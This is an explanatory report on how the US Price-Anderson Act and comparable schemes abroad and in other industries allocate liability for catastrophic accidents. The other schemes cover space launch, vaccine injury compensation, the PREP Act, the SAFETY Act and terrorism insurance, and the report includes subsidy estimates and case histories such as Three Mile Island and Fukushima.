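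Time limits on claims also matter, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure. The 1966 law let defendants reject claims made more than ten years after the accident. Congress extended the limit to twenty years in 1975 and abolished it in 1988. Claimants now have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the injury and its cause.

These advantages apply only to serious releases. The NRC decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so its neighbors had to rely on ordinary tort law.

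The Act also bars punitive damages against anyone for whom the federal government must make indemnity payments. It is unclear whether this protects the owner of a large reactor when private money covers all the claims. The NRC's 2021 report recommended that Congress clarify the rule, but the 2024 renewal left the wording unchanged.

### How the cost moved from taxpayers to the industry

Congress began reducing the government's share in 1965. The federal indemnity would fall by one dollar for each dollar of private insurance above $60 million. *Public Law 94-197* (1975) made a larger change by introducing retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor. Each new reactor then reduced the government's commitment by another $5 million.

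In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and private insurance had grown to $160 million. Together they reached the $560 million cap, so the government would no longer have to pay anything under its indemnity for large reactors.

| Date | Site insurance | Retrospective premiums | Federal indemnity | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 0 | 500 | 560 |
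| November 1982 | 160 | 400 | 0 | 560 |
| July 2025 | 500 | 15,763 | 0 | 16,263 |

*Who covers an accident at a large commercial reactor, in millions of dollars at the time. The 2025 premiums include the surcharge.*

At first this helped taxpayers without giving victims any more money. The cap stayed at $560 million from 1957 to 1982, while inflation cut its value by about 70 percent, to $1.48 billion in 2019 prices. The main increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor. Congress raised it again in 2005, to $95.8 million, and the NRC has since adjusted it for inflation.

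The government still indemnifies smaller reactors much as it did in 1957. In most cases, their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, under a formula based on the reactor's power and the number of people living nearby. A reactor that produces 150 megawatts of heat, generates less than 100 megawatts of electricity and stands in a thinly populated area would need $27.8 million of insurance. The government would cover the next $500 million, bringing the liability cap to $527.8 million, about a thirtieth of the cap for a large reactor.

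Several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts count as one if they share a site and together generate no more than 1,300 megawatts. Four 300-megawatt reactors at one site would therefore owe a single retrospective premium of up to $158 million, while four large reactors would owe up to $632 million.

### The Energy Department's contractors

The Department of Energy must still use public money to indemnify contractors whose work could cause a nuclear accident, including the companies and universities that run its nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The 2005 amendments set the indemnity at $10 billion per accident, adjusted for inflation, and the cap on the contractors' liability rises with it. The department can choose to require contractors to carry some insurance of their own, but there is no industry pool to pay claims before taxpayers do.

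Brown (2021), in comments to the department on behalf of a group of contractors, wrote that the potential liability was too great for most contractors to take on the work without the indemnity. Like General Electric in 1957, these companies wanted the protection they were arguing for, although the department could hardly find a private insurer to cover the same risk.

Unlike many federal indemnities, this one covers even gross negligence and willful misconduct. The department defends this by arguing that the public suffers the same harm whatever the contractor's state of mind. But a reckless contractor might then pay nothing toward the damage, and the Act also bars punitive damages.

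When Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act in 1988, it added civil penalties to hold contractors financially accountable for unsafe work while still guaranteeing compensation to victims. Under section 234A of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the Department of Energy can fine an indemnified contractor, subcontractor or supplier up to $100,000, before adjustment for inflation, for each violation of its nuclear safety rules. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 30-day violation could lead to a $3 million fine.

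The department can impose these fines even if no accident has occurred, but they are tiny compared with the harm that the indemnity covers. Congress originally exempted several nonprofit laboratory operators. In 2005 it ended that exemption but limited a nonprofit's total penalties to the fees it earned under the contract in a year.

### Duke Power and the challenge to the cap

In the 1970s the Carolina Environmental Study Group joined with a labor union and people living near two plants that Duke Power was building to sue to overturn the liability cap. They argued that the cap denied due process because it could deprive victims of most of their compensation, and that it denied equal protection because it treated people hurt in nuclear accidents worse than people hurt in other ways. A federal district court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental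 Study Group* (1978).

The plaintiffs first had to show that the Act was harming them, although no accident had happened. The Court accepted that Duke would probably not finish the plants without the cap, and that the plants would immediately affect their neighbors, for example by warming nearby lakes. The industry's insistence that it needed a cap therefore helped the plaintiffs bring their case, but it also helped defeat them because it gave Congress a rational reason to impose one.

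On due process, the Court treated the Act as ordinary economic legislation, which judges uphold unless it is arbitrary or irrational. It acknowledged that any cap would be somewhat arbitrary but considered $560 million reasonable, given the small chance of a larger accident and Congress's commitment to act if one occurred. It also found that the Act gave victims a fair substitute for the lawsuits they gave up. They could count on a $560 million fund and simpler claims, whereas without the Act a utility might have run out of money early on. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the Constitution required a substitute.

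The district court had also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the cap did not weaken the NRC's licensing process and the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. The Court rejected the equal protection argument for much the same reason as the due process one, holding that Congress's goal of having private companies develop nuclear power justified treating nuclear accidents differently.

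The ruling established that Congress may cap nuclear liability, but not that this cap was the best one. The Court relied heavily on the promise of further help if damages exceeded the cap, a promise that no accident has yet tested.

### The 2024 renewal

Congress most recently renewed the Act on March 23, 2024, in a spending law, Public Law 118-47. The law moved the Act's expiry date from December 31, 2025, to December 31, 2065. It also raised the limit on the Energy Department's indemnity for accidents outside the United States from $500 million to $2 billion. It did not change the retrospective premiums or the method of setting the domestic cap.

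Some accounts give the wrong expiration year for the Price-Anderson Act. Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizing Price-Anderson Act Is Vote of Confidence for Nuclear* gives 2061, which is when the NRC and the Energy Department must next report to Congress on whether to keep or change the Act. Others give 2045 and attribute the renewal to the ADVANCE Act, a separate nuclear law from July 2024. That error probably comes from an earlier Senate bill. The Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy* reports that the Senate had proposed a 20-year extension and the House a 40-year one, and that the spending law adopted the House version.

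The NRC had recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act by only ten years. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), it wanted a shorter period mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor. Congress instead extended the Act by 40 years, which gave the industry more certainty, though Congress can still amend the Act at any time.

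The 2065 deadline applies only to new reactors and new contracts. Reactors that already had a license or construction permit by then would stay in the scheme, and the Energy Department's existing indemnities would remain in force.

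## What has nuclear liability law done for safety, investment and victims?

No American nuclear accident has come close to the Price-Anderson cap, so the scheme has never been tested by the kind of accident Congress designed it for. Any verdict must rest on less direct evidence, such as what the cap is worth to reactor owners and how countries with different rules have fared.

### What is the cap worth to reactor owners?

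A liability cap saves a reactor owner money even if no accident happens, because the owner doesn't have to insure against losses above the cap. The economist Anthony Heyes, in the magazine *Regulation* (2002), compares this to a government offer to pay his car insurance, which would help him whether or not he crashed. Economists call the saving an implicit subsidy, and estimate it by calculating what the missing insurance would cost.

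*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the original $560 million cap, and at $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to the premiums that owners paid for their first $160 million of cover and the NRC's probability of a worst-case accident. The curve gave them a probability for accidents of every size, which they used to value the losses above the cap.

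In a comment on that article, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) pointed out that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that insurers paid only when the total damage was below $160 million. Insurers actually pay the first $160 million of damage from any accident. Part of each premium therefore covers large accidents, so less of it covers small ones than Dubin and Rothwell had thought. With this correction, the same method gave $13.3 million under the old cap and $2.3 million under the new one.

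In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* made an estimate without using premiums. It combined the NRC's accident probabilities for the Surry plant in Virginia with an Energy Department model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia, and valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The result was only $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1 percent of the cost of generating electricity at a new plant.

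| Estimate | Liability cap | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $0.6 million |

*Estimates of the Price-Anderson subsidy, not adjusted for inflation.*

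The Congressional Budget Office's result of $600,000 a year doesn't follow from its inputs. The office describes an accident that costs $500 billion and happens three times in 100 million years, which gives an expected cost of $15,000 a year. To reach $600,000, the accident would have to be 40 times as likely, or slightly more than once in a million years. The office quotes a limit of once in a million years for a fire that kills more than 1,000 people, so it may have used something close to that figure instead.

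The estimates in the table vary partly because the caps differ, but much of the remaining spread comes from assumptions about accidents that have never happened. In *Capping Environmental Liability*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied their method to a Canadian reactor under ten different assumptions about the worst case. If that accident had a one-in-a-million chance each year, raising its cost from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the subsidy from $0.67 million to $164 million a year, in Canadian dollars. Making the accident ten times as likely at most roughly doubled the subsidy.

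Heyes came to distrust the whole method because it assumes that insurers know the true risk when they set premiums. He thought his own estimate was no closer to the truth than the one he had corrected. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the liability policies, told the NRC's consultants for their 2021 report that it has too little accident data to calculate premiums and relies on judgment, which supports his objection. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, ANI also puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve and refunds what it has not needed after ten years. Owners eventually got back 70 percent of what they had paid in 2008. Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The highest estimate in the table comes to about 0.75 cents for a large reactor.

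These estimates also compare a capped owner with one that insures itself against every possible loss. Without the Act, a utility would more likely have bought whatever insurance it could find and gone bankrupt after a severe accident. Rothwell later made a similar argument and concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy" (quoted in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights). The public still bears the risk above the cap, but it would have borne much of that risk anyway, so the cap is worth less to owners than the table suggests.

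### Did the cap bring investment?

General Electric and the large utilities refused to go ahead without a cap because they worried about a single ruinous loss that they could not insure. A saving of a few million dollars a year seems too small to explain their refusal. Canadian utilities shared the worry about a ruinous loss. Heyes and Liston-Heyes quote a vice president of New Brunswick Power, who said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau plant.

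A cap on liability may have been necessary to get reactors built, but it wasn't enough. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978, although the cap remained in force. The main obstacle was cost. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that, without carbon charges or new subsidies, electricity from a new nuclear plant would cost about 30 percent more than electricity from a conventional coal or gas plant.

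### What did Three Mile Island cost, and who paid?

The insurers' representatives arrived the day after the Three Mile Island accident of March 28, 1979, and opened a local office on March 31, according to the American Nuclear Society, a professional body. The insurers paid the living expenses of families who had left, without requiring proof of fault. These payments came to about $1.2 million for 3,170 claimants, or roughly $380 each. The insurers also paid more than $92,000 in lost wages.

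Other claims took much longer. The insurers settled hundreds of individual claims and a class action for local residents' economic losses. The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island settlements total $3.3 million* reported on 19 injury cases, including one in which a five-year-old boy received almost $1.1 million. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the NRC says, the insurers had paid about $71 million, including legal costs. This was less than the $140 million of cover available at the time of the accident, so the owners of other reactors never had to contribute.

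Much of the money spent on nuclear claims has gone to lawyers and investigators. Between 1957 and 2018, ANI spent nearly $2.50 on handling claims for every dollar it paid to claimants. Excluding Three Mile Island and one other large case, the ratio was almost 15 to 1. ANI attributes this to courts exposing claims with no basis. Spending would also be high relative to payouts if real victims struggled to prove that radiation had caused their cancers.

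The accident cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the insurers. Cleaning up the damaged reactor took about 12 years and $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers paid. The company, General Public Utilities, also had to buy replacement power, and state regulators stopped it from earning a return on the plant. The undamaged reactor on the same site did not restart until October 1985. The company sued the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, for $4 billion, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Three Mile Island suit resolved out of court* (1983) reported that the company settled for rebates of up to $37 million on future purchases.

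### Who made American reactors safer?

ANI inspects the plants it covers and rates their engineering, based on factors such as each plant's radiation releases and its record with the regulator. According to *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), a good rating in 1987 could cut the premium by up to 20 percent and a bad one could raise it by up to 30 percent. The average premium was about $800,000, so going from the worst rating to the best would save an owner about $400,000 a year. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the first utilities to install the emergency systems the NRC required after Three Mile Island would spend $17 million. The largest possible saving on premiums would have taken more than 40 years to cover that.

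ANI's ratings seem to identify the safer plants. Trout reports that they correlate with NRC reports and with the industry's own private safety index. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants*, also presents evidence that premiums are related to safety. But some correlation is inevitable, because ANI considers a plant's regulatory record when rating it, and the correlation doesn't show whether any owner improved a plant to get a lower premium.

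Trout also argues that insurers judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, whereas an official report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But Dubin and Rothwell, who made a similar calculation in 1987, warned that premiums might be high because of insurers' administrative costs rather than the accidents they expected.

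The retrospective premium is a weaker incentive, because every owner pays the same amount per reactor no matter how safely the reactor operates. Dubin and Rothwell modeled how long a typical utility would wait before installing the new emergency systems. The wait was 3.81 years with a retrospective premium of $5 million and 3.58 years with a premium of $65 million. It fell to 1.65 years if installing the systems also cut the utility's premium by 30 percent. These numbers depend on assumed costs, but the result agrees with the earlier comparison between flat and risk-based premiums. In 1988 Congress raised the premium to $63 million and kept it flat.

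Three Mile Island led the industry to create two institutions that monitor plants more closely. One of them, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), founded in 1980, is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures. It covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacement power during long shutdowns. In 2019 it also carried 27 percent of the risk on ANI's liability policies. Because NEIL's members help pay for each other's accidents, each has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. Trout recommends a similar mutual for AI developers.

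The other institution is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up in 1979. It sends teams that include staff from other utilities to review each plant, and reports the results privately to chief executives. INPO cannot fine anyone or revoke a license. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to the executives' involvement and the severity of the reviews. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating can raise a plant's premiums.

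American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent by the late 2000s. This measures reliability rather than safety, although a plant that rarely breaks down is usually well maintained. The NRC tracks a more direct measure of safety, the events that could have led to reactor damage. In the decade to 2020, these events declined in six of the NRC's eight categories and were flat in the other two.

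Liability law probably deserves only a small share of the credit. Compulsory insurance had been in place for 22 years when Three Mile Island melted down, while NEIL, INPO and many of the stricter NRC rules came afterwards. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that fear of enormous damages claims motivates INPO, but in 1979 an owner could owe a retrospective premium of at most $5 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant. Owners had much stronger reasons to want the whole industry to improve, since they faced the prospect of new regulations, public hostility and a billion-dollar cleanup at their own plants. The retrospective premium has mattered more since 1988, but by then INPO was almost a decade old.

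The American response to the 2011 Fukushima accident also suggests that regulators did more than insurers. Many American reactors had the same type of containment as the damaged Japanese ones, including 19 still operating a decade later. The NRC ordered plants to prepare for a complete loss of power, and the industry stocked two national centers with spare emergency equipment. One insurer left ANI, but the accident did not lead ANI to change its premiums. ANI may have thought its premiums already reflected the risk, but leaving them unchanged gave owners no new reason to act.

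### Unlimited liability and Fukushima

Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963. Both make the operator strictly liable and use legal channeling, so victims cannot sue the company that built the reactor. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. Operators must carry insurance or another financial guarantee, and governments may cap the operator's liability. The courts of the country where the accident happened usually hear all the claims, including those from neighboring countries.

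These schemes guarantee victims much less private money than the American one does. Arceneaux and colleagues found that the United States had $13.4 billion available in 2019, more than the next ten countries combined. Germany had $2.8 billion, France had less than $0.8 billion despite operating 56 reactors, and China had $48 million. Unlike the United States, most of these countries had no arrangement for collecting money from the rest of the industry after an accident.

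Japan belongs to neither convention, but its 1961 law also channels strict liability to the operator, and it sets no cap. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima plant, was therefore liable for everything its victims could claim, though the law required it to arrange only about $1.1 billion of cover in advance. The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government declined to apply the exemption.

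TEPCO could not pay on its own, so in May 2011 it accepted state support on terms that included no upper limit on compensation. A new state-backed institution supplied the money, using government bonds initially worth 5 trillion yen (about $60 billion) and contributions from Japan's other nuclear utilities. In 2012 the government bought a controlling stake in TEPCO. Japan in effect created a retrospective premium and a state backstop after the accident, whereas American reactor owners had accepted their obligations beforehand.

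Victims did better under the rescue than they would have in a bankruptcy, where they would have competed with TEPCO's lenders. They have received more than 10 trillion yen, many times what the compulsory cover would have paid. These payments depended on a government that was willing and able to borrow huge sums. The rescue also spared TEPCO's shareholders from losing everything, and outcomes like this encourage charity hazard.

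Unlimited liability also did not lead TEPCO to protect the plant. In 2008 its engineers used a government earthquake assessment to calculate that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters. Managers asked for further study and did not build new defenses. Shareholders later sued former executives on the company's behalf, and in 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen, far more than they could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025. It held that the assessment was not reliable enough that the executives should have foreseen such a tsunami and shut down the plant.

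If the High Court was right, the executives didn't recognize the danger, so a larger potential bill would have made little difference. Regulation also had gaps: an NRC comparison found that Japanese rules at the time did not cover a complete loss of power and that there was no apparent guidance on tsunamis. Unlimited liability did not lead the company to build a seawall or ensure that it could pay for the damage, though one accident cannot prove that such liability never deters.

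### India's experiment with supplier liability

India tried making suppliers share the cost of accidents they caused. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 made the operator strictly liable for up to 15 billion rupees, about $160 million at recent exchange rates. The government would pay further claims up to a total of 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several major currencies), or a little over $400 million. These provisions resembled the Paris and Vienna conventions, but section 17(b) also let the operator recover what it had paid from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard service had caused the accident, even if their contract said nothing about it.

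Many Indians wanted suppliers to share responsibility because of the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands and whose victims received little compensation. Supplier liability also has an economic justification, since a manufacturer can often prevent a design fault more cheaply than the operator can, making it the least-cost avoider. Channeling liability to the operator removes one of the manufacturer's reasons to prevent such faults.

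American and French manufacturers stayed away. Section 17(b) exposed suppliers to at most about $160 million, because the operator could recover no more than it had paid. That was a manageable sum for a company like General Electric. Suppliers also worried about section 46, which preserved other Indian laws and might have let victims sue them for much more, though the government denied that it would. In 2015 Indian insurers set up a pool to cover operators and suppliers, but the American and French projects still did not reach construction.

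India aimed for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but reached only 6,780. The liability law was one reason. It exposed suppliers to a risk they did not face in most other countries, and they could sell elsewhere. Russia continued to build reactors at Kudankulam under an agreement that predated the law. Foreign reactors were also expensive, local people opposed some of the sites, and Westinghouse, one of the main potential suppliers, filed for bankruptcy in 2017.

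In December 2025 India replaced the law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, known as the SHANTI Act. It opens the industry to private operators and limits claims against suppliers to cases where a contract provides for them or someone intended to cause the damage. The operator's cap now depends on the reactor's size:

| Heat output of reactor | Operator's liability cap |
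|---|---|
| Above 3,600 megawatts | 30 billion rupees |
| 1,500 to 3,600 megawatts | 15 billion rupees |
| 750 to 1,500 megawatts | 7.5 billion rupees |
| 150 to 750 megawatts | 3 billion rupees |
| Up to 150 megawatts | 1 billion rupees |

The government remains responsible for claims above the operator's cap, up to the same total of 300 million special drawing rights. Suppliers have gained protection, and operators of small reactors owe less than before, but the law does not guarantee victims more money. A large reactor takes many years to plan and build, so it is too early to know whether the change will bring the investment India wants.

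## How have governments shielded space launch, vaccines and other industries?

Nuclear power is unusual because every other reactor owner may have to help pay for one company's accident. Congress has protected several other industries from ruinous claims since the 1950s, but taxpayers, customers or the victims themselves usually bear the losses that private insurance doesn't cover. Some of these schemes compensate people more reliably than lawsuits would, while others mostly just block lawsuits.

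### Space launch

After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, President Reagan took the shuttle out of the commercial satellite launch market. Private rocket companies had to fill the gap, but they could not insure against the worst imaginable crash. Their European rival Arianespace did not need such insurance, because the French government covered its liability above 400 million francs (about $70 million). Congress created an American indemnity in 1988 to help the new industry develop, as SpacePolicyOnline's *SASC Tees Up Extension of FAA Learning Period and Third Party Indemnification* recounts.

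The U.S. government already carried part of this risk. Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable if a rocket launched from its territory causes damage on the ground in another country, even if nobody was careless. If an American rocket fell on a Mexican town, Mexico could claim compensation from the U.S. government whether or not it had indemnified the launch company.

Launch companies have to cover the first layer of loss. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, estimates a "maximum probable loss" for each one, and the company must buy that much insurance or show that it could pay. The FAA sets the figure so that third-party claims have less than a one in ten million chance of exceeding it. According to PolicyRisk's *Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, the requirement is capped at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million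 for government property, or at the most the world market reasonably offers if that is less.

If claims exceed the company's insurance, the government may pay up to $1.5 billion of the excess, plus inflation since 1989, under the statute that Justia reproduces. That limit is roughly $4 billion today. The company pays no premium for this cover, but payment is not guaranteed. PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* notes that Congress must first provide the money or approve the payment. The government also won't pay for harm caused by the company's willful misconduct.

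The company is liable again for losses above the government's layer, so the scheme does not cap its liability. Suppose a rocket hits a city and causes $10 billion in damage, and the launch company has $500 million of insurance and $3 billion of other assets. The insurer pays $500 million, the government pays about $4 billion if Congress agrees, and the company pays $3 billion and goes bankrupt, leaving the victims with about $2.5 billion in uncompensated losses.

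Such an accident is very unlikely if the FAA's estimates are right. Over 10,000 launches, the chance of any launch causing claims above the maximum probable loss would be about one in 1,000. But GAO warned in 2012 that the FAA had valued each casualty at $3 million since 1988. If that figure is too low, companies buy too little insurance and taxpayers carry more of the risk.

The law also stops the companies involved in a launch from suing each other. Each signs a waiver accepting responsibility for damage to its own property and injuries to its own employees. If a faulty rocket destroys a $300 million satellite, the satellite's owner bears the loss or claims on its own insurance. These waivers don't bind third parties, who can still sue.

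In return for the indemnity, companies must meet the FAA's licensing rules, which allow no more than one expected public casualty per 10,000 launches. The FAA replaced separate rules for different vehicles with a single set, which has applied to every license since March 10, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*). *Trump Administration Moves to Ease Rocket Launch Safety Laws* (Kluger, 2026) reports that the transportation secretary proposed two changes in December that may soon loosen the rules, as part of a drive to reach 10,000 launches by 2035. Weaker rules would do less to limit the moral hazard that the indemnity creates.

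The indemnity has always been temporary, though Congress has renewed it many times. It was due to expire in September 2025, but a defense law passed in December 2024 extended it through September 2028, according to SpaceNews. No accident has yet required the government to pay.

### Vaccines and the swine flu indemnity

A launch company can reasonably expect never to injure a bystander, but a vaccine given to millions of people will probably harm a few of them, however carefully the manufacturer makes it.

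This became a political problem in 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the manufacturers refused to supply the vaccine without protection from liability. In August Congress required anyone injured by the vaccine to sue the United States instead of the manufacturer. The government could then recover the money from a manufacturer that had been negligent or had broken its contract.

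More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn. Officials stopped the campaign in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. About 4,000 people filed claims, and the government eventually paid roughly $90 million, or about $2 for each person vaccinated.

In the early 1980s, parents filed many lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine then in use. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a more permanent solution for childhood vaccines, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which began taking claims in 1988.

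A tax on vaccines pays for the program. The rate is 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents, so the tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The rate does not depend on how often a vaccine injures people, so a manufacturer with a safer product pays no less.

Claimants file against the government in the US Court of Federal Claims and don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon they must appear. If an injury matches the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine caused it (Federal Register notice, 2026). The program pays medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It also generally pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails.

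People who reject the program's decision can sue the manufacturer, but only on a few grounds. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the 1986 law bars any claim that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. A manufacturer can still be liable for a contaminated batch.

### The PREP Act and its separate fund

Fear of a bird flu pandemic led Congress to give broader protection in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. Once the health secretary issues a declaration, those who make, distribute or administer the vaccines, drugs and devices it covers are immune from almost all claims for injuries from these products. The only exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Plaintiffs must sue in federal court in Washington, D.C., and prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in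 most civil cases.

Everyone else has to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program within a year of receiving the product. Government officials decide the claims, and applicants can't appeal to a court. The program pays medical costs and lost income, but not legal fees or compensation for pain and suffering. Taxpayers fund the program without any contribution from manufacturers.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) publishes figures for both injury compensation programs, in *Data & Statistics* (2026) for the routine vaccine program and in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) for the PREP Act program.

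| | Vaccine Injury Compensation Program | PREP Act fund |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 1988 to August 1, 2026 | Fiscal year 2010 to June 1, 2026 |
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Claims eligible for compensation | 13,310 | 149 |
| Eligible claims as a share of decisions | 50 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Awards paid | 13,283 | 90 |

The older program has paid claimants about $5 billion, an average of $378,000 per award. Claimants succeed more often now than the table suggests. About a third of all dismissals came in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, after the court had rejected test cases claiming that vaccines cause autism. In fiscal year 2025, the program compensated 80 percent of the claimants whose cases it decided. Claims still take two to three years on average, although Congress wanted a quick alternative to lawsuits.

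An award does not prove that a vaccine caused an injury. HRSA says about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the government did not conclude that it had. HRSA also says the program compensated about one person for every million doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its totals of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses come to about two per million.

Officials denied 7,855 claims under the PREP Act, 3,081 because they lacked the required medical records and 2,673 because they missed the one-year deadline. Only 1,682, about a fifth, failed because the applicant could not meet the standard of proof or had no covered injury. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that nearly all the claims were medically baseless. Almost all claims under the Act concern COVID-19 products. By June 2026, 60 COVID-19 claimants had received money and 6,745 were still waiting for a decision.

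### What changed for vaccines in 2025 and 2026

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office, has changed vaccine policy more than the liability rules. He dismissed all 17 members of the government's vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including flu and rotavirus vaccines. A federal court blocked key parts of the changes in March. In October Kennedy opened a clinic for people who report health problems after vaccination and began a wider effort to document such cases, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*.

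These changes could still affect compensation, because fewer new vaccines can qualify for the tax-funded program if the CDC recommends fewer. A slide presentation by HRSA (2025) lists three conditions for adding a vaccine: the CDC must recommend it for routine use in children or pregnant women, Congress must tax it, and the health secretary must add it by regulation.

Kennedy also moved to end the emergency declarations that had allowed COVID-19 products onto the market without full approval. The change takes effect after 180 days for devices and after a year for drugs and vaccines, according to Rhoades and Valcarcel (2026) in *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations*. The immunity rests on a different declaration, which the previous administration had extended to the end of 2029. It therefore remains in place, as Kyrylenko (2026) notes in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA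 Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*, an article in a conservative magazine.

### Security technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies worried that lawsuits could ruin them if a bomb detector or security service they sold failed to stop another attack. The SAFETY Act of 2002 limits their liability for harm from acts of terrorism, but only if the Department of Homeland Security has reviewed the product or service first.

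The department offers two main levels of protection. Before granting the lower level, called designation, it considers whether the technology works, how large the potential liability is, and whether the company would sell it without protection. It then decides how much insurance the seller must carry, and that amount becomes the liability cap. Victims can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers, and can't recover punitive damages. If the department required $100 million of insurance and the seller was responsible for $1 billion of harm from an attack, victims could recover at most $100 million from the seller. The Act provides no public money for the rest.

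Certification, the higher level, requires a further review of whether the product is safe and performs as intended. The seller is then presumed to qualify for the government contractor defense, which normally protects companies that build equipment to government specifications. Victims can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department, and otherwise they may recover nothing from the seller.

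The Act has no expiry date, but courts have had little chance to interpret it. The best-known dispute followed the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, in which a gunman fired on a concert from a hotel owned by MGM Resorts. A security company working at the concert had services certified under the Act. MGM argued that the certification protected it too, and in 2018 it sued more than 1,000 victims, asking a court to declare that it owed them nothing. MGM settled for up to $800 million before any court ruled on the argument.

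### Terrorism insurance

The 2001 attacks also changed what insurers were willing to cover. Until then, ordinary commercial policies included terrorism. Hemenway (2026) reports in *7-Year Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* that insurers then asked state regulators to let them exclude it, and most regulators had agreed by early 2002. Without terrorism cover, developers struggled to borrow for new buildings. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act later that year.

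The Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and promises them government help with the largest losses. The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses exceed $200 million in the year. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the relevant premiums it earned in the previous year. Above that, the government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays the rest. Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles have to pay for losses beyond $100 billion a year.

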